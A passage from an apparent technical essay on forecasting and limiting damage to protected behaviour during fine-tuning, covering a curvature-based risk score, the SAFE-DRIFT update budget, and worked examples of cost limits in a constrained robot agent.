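For the same reason, the score cannot be used as a forecast. Its proponents say it can assess risk before deployment using only the training data and F, but it also requires Δ, which exists only after training. In the two-weight example, the finished change at time 1 gives a score of 0.65, whereas the initial direction (1, 0) gives 0. By the time the score is available, a developer could test the model directly by sending it harmful requests. *Behavioral Experiments for Understanding Catastrophic Forgetting* (2021) had already noted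 that most analyses of forgetting depend on the finished weights. It reports that a single curvature-corrected gradient of the new task was enough to explain forgetting in its own experiments.

In *SAFE-DRIFT*, Jung, Pandia and colleagues (2026) use the same quadratic form before training to find the update that helps the new task most while keeping ½ ΔᵀFΔ within a budget, with F measured on behaviour they want to preserve. When both that budget and a limit on the update's length bind, the solution points along −(F + αI)⁻¹g, where I is the identity matrix and α is a positive number that depends on the two limits. This shrinks movement most in the most sensitive directions. They then choose training examples whose combined gradient is close to that update.

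For a small update, their budget also limits the harm. Ignoring higher-order terms, a budget of 0.02 allows the average probability of an undesirable answer to rise by at most 10 percentage points. But the prediction uses only the initial gradients, so in the two-weight example the method would leave (1, 0) unchanged and predict no harm. Even so, Jung and colleagues report less damage to the protected behaviour in tests on coding, medical questions, emotional support and following instructions, so the prediction can evidently be useful even though it ignores curvature.

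### A cost with slack still has a gradient

An agent trained under a cost limit usually stops at a cost it could still reduce, so s is not zero. *Local vs Global continual learning* (2024) writes forgetting as a gradient term plus a curvature term, and the same expansion works for a retained cost. With Q for the matrix of the old cost's second derivatives,

C(θ(t)) − C(θ*) ≈ −t (r · s) + (t²/2)(s · Hr + r · Qr).

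If r and s start at right angles, the first term is zero and the cost changes in proportion to t². This is faster at first than t⁴, but the cost may rise or fall.

Suppose the old cost is 24.6 + y + 5y², the limit is 25 and the new loss is the same as before. At the start r = (1, 0) and s = (0, −1), so there is no conflict, but the path bends, which raises y and uses up the slack of 0.4 by time 0.89. If the cost were 24.6 − y + 5y² instead, the same bend would lower the cost until about time 0.63, then raise it to only 0.07 above its starting value by time 1. Curvature can therefore break a cost limit without any initial conflict, but the claim that harm is inevitable does not hold here.

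A nonzero s also makes the problem easier to detect. With the first of these costs and steps of 0.1, remeasured projection detects the conflict at the second step and keeps y at zero. The overlap score would be a poor substitute for s here because it measures how far behaviour has changed, so an arm that gives the mug more room would score as damaged.

Nobody knows how often a robot would have to return to its old task to keep s up to date. ASCENT's interval of 16 steps comes from language models, and none of these studies measured how quickly s turns in an agent with a cost limit.
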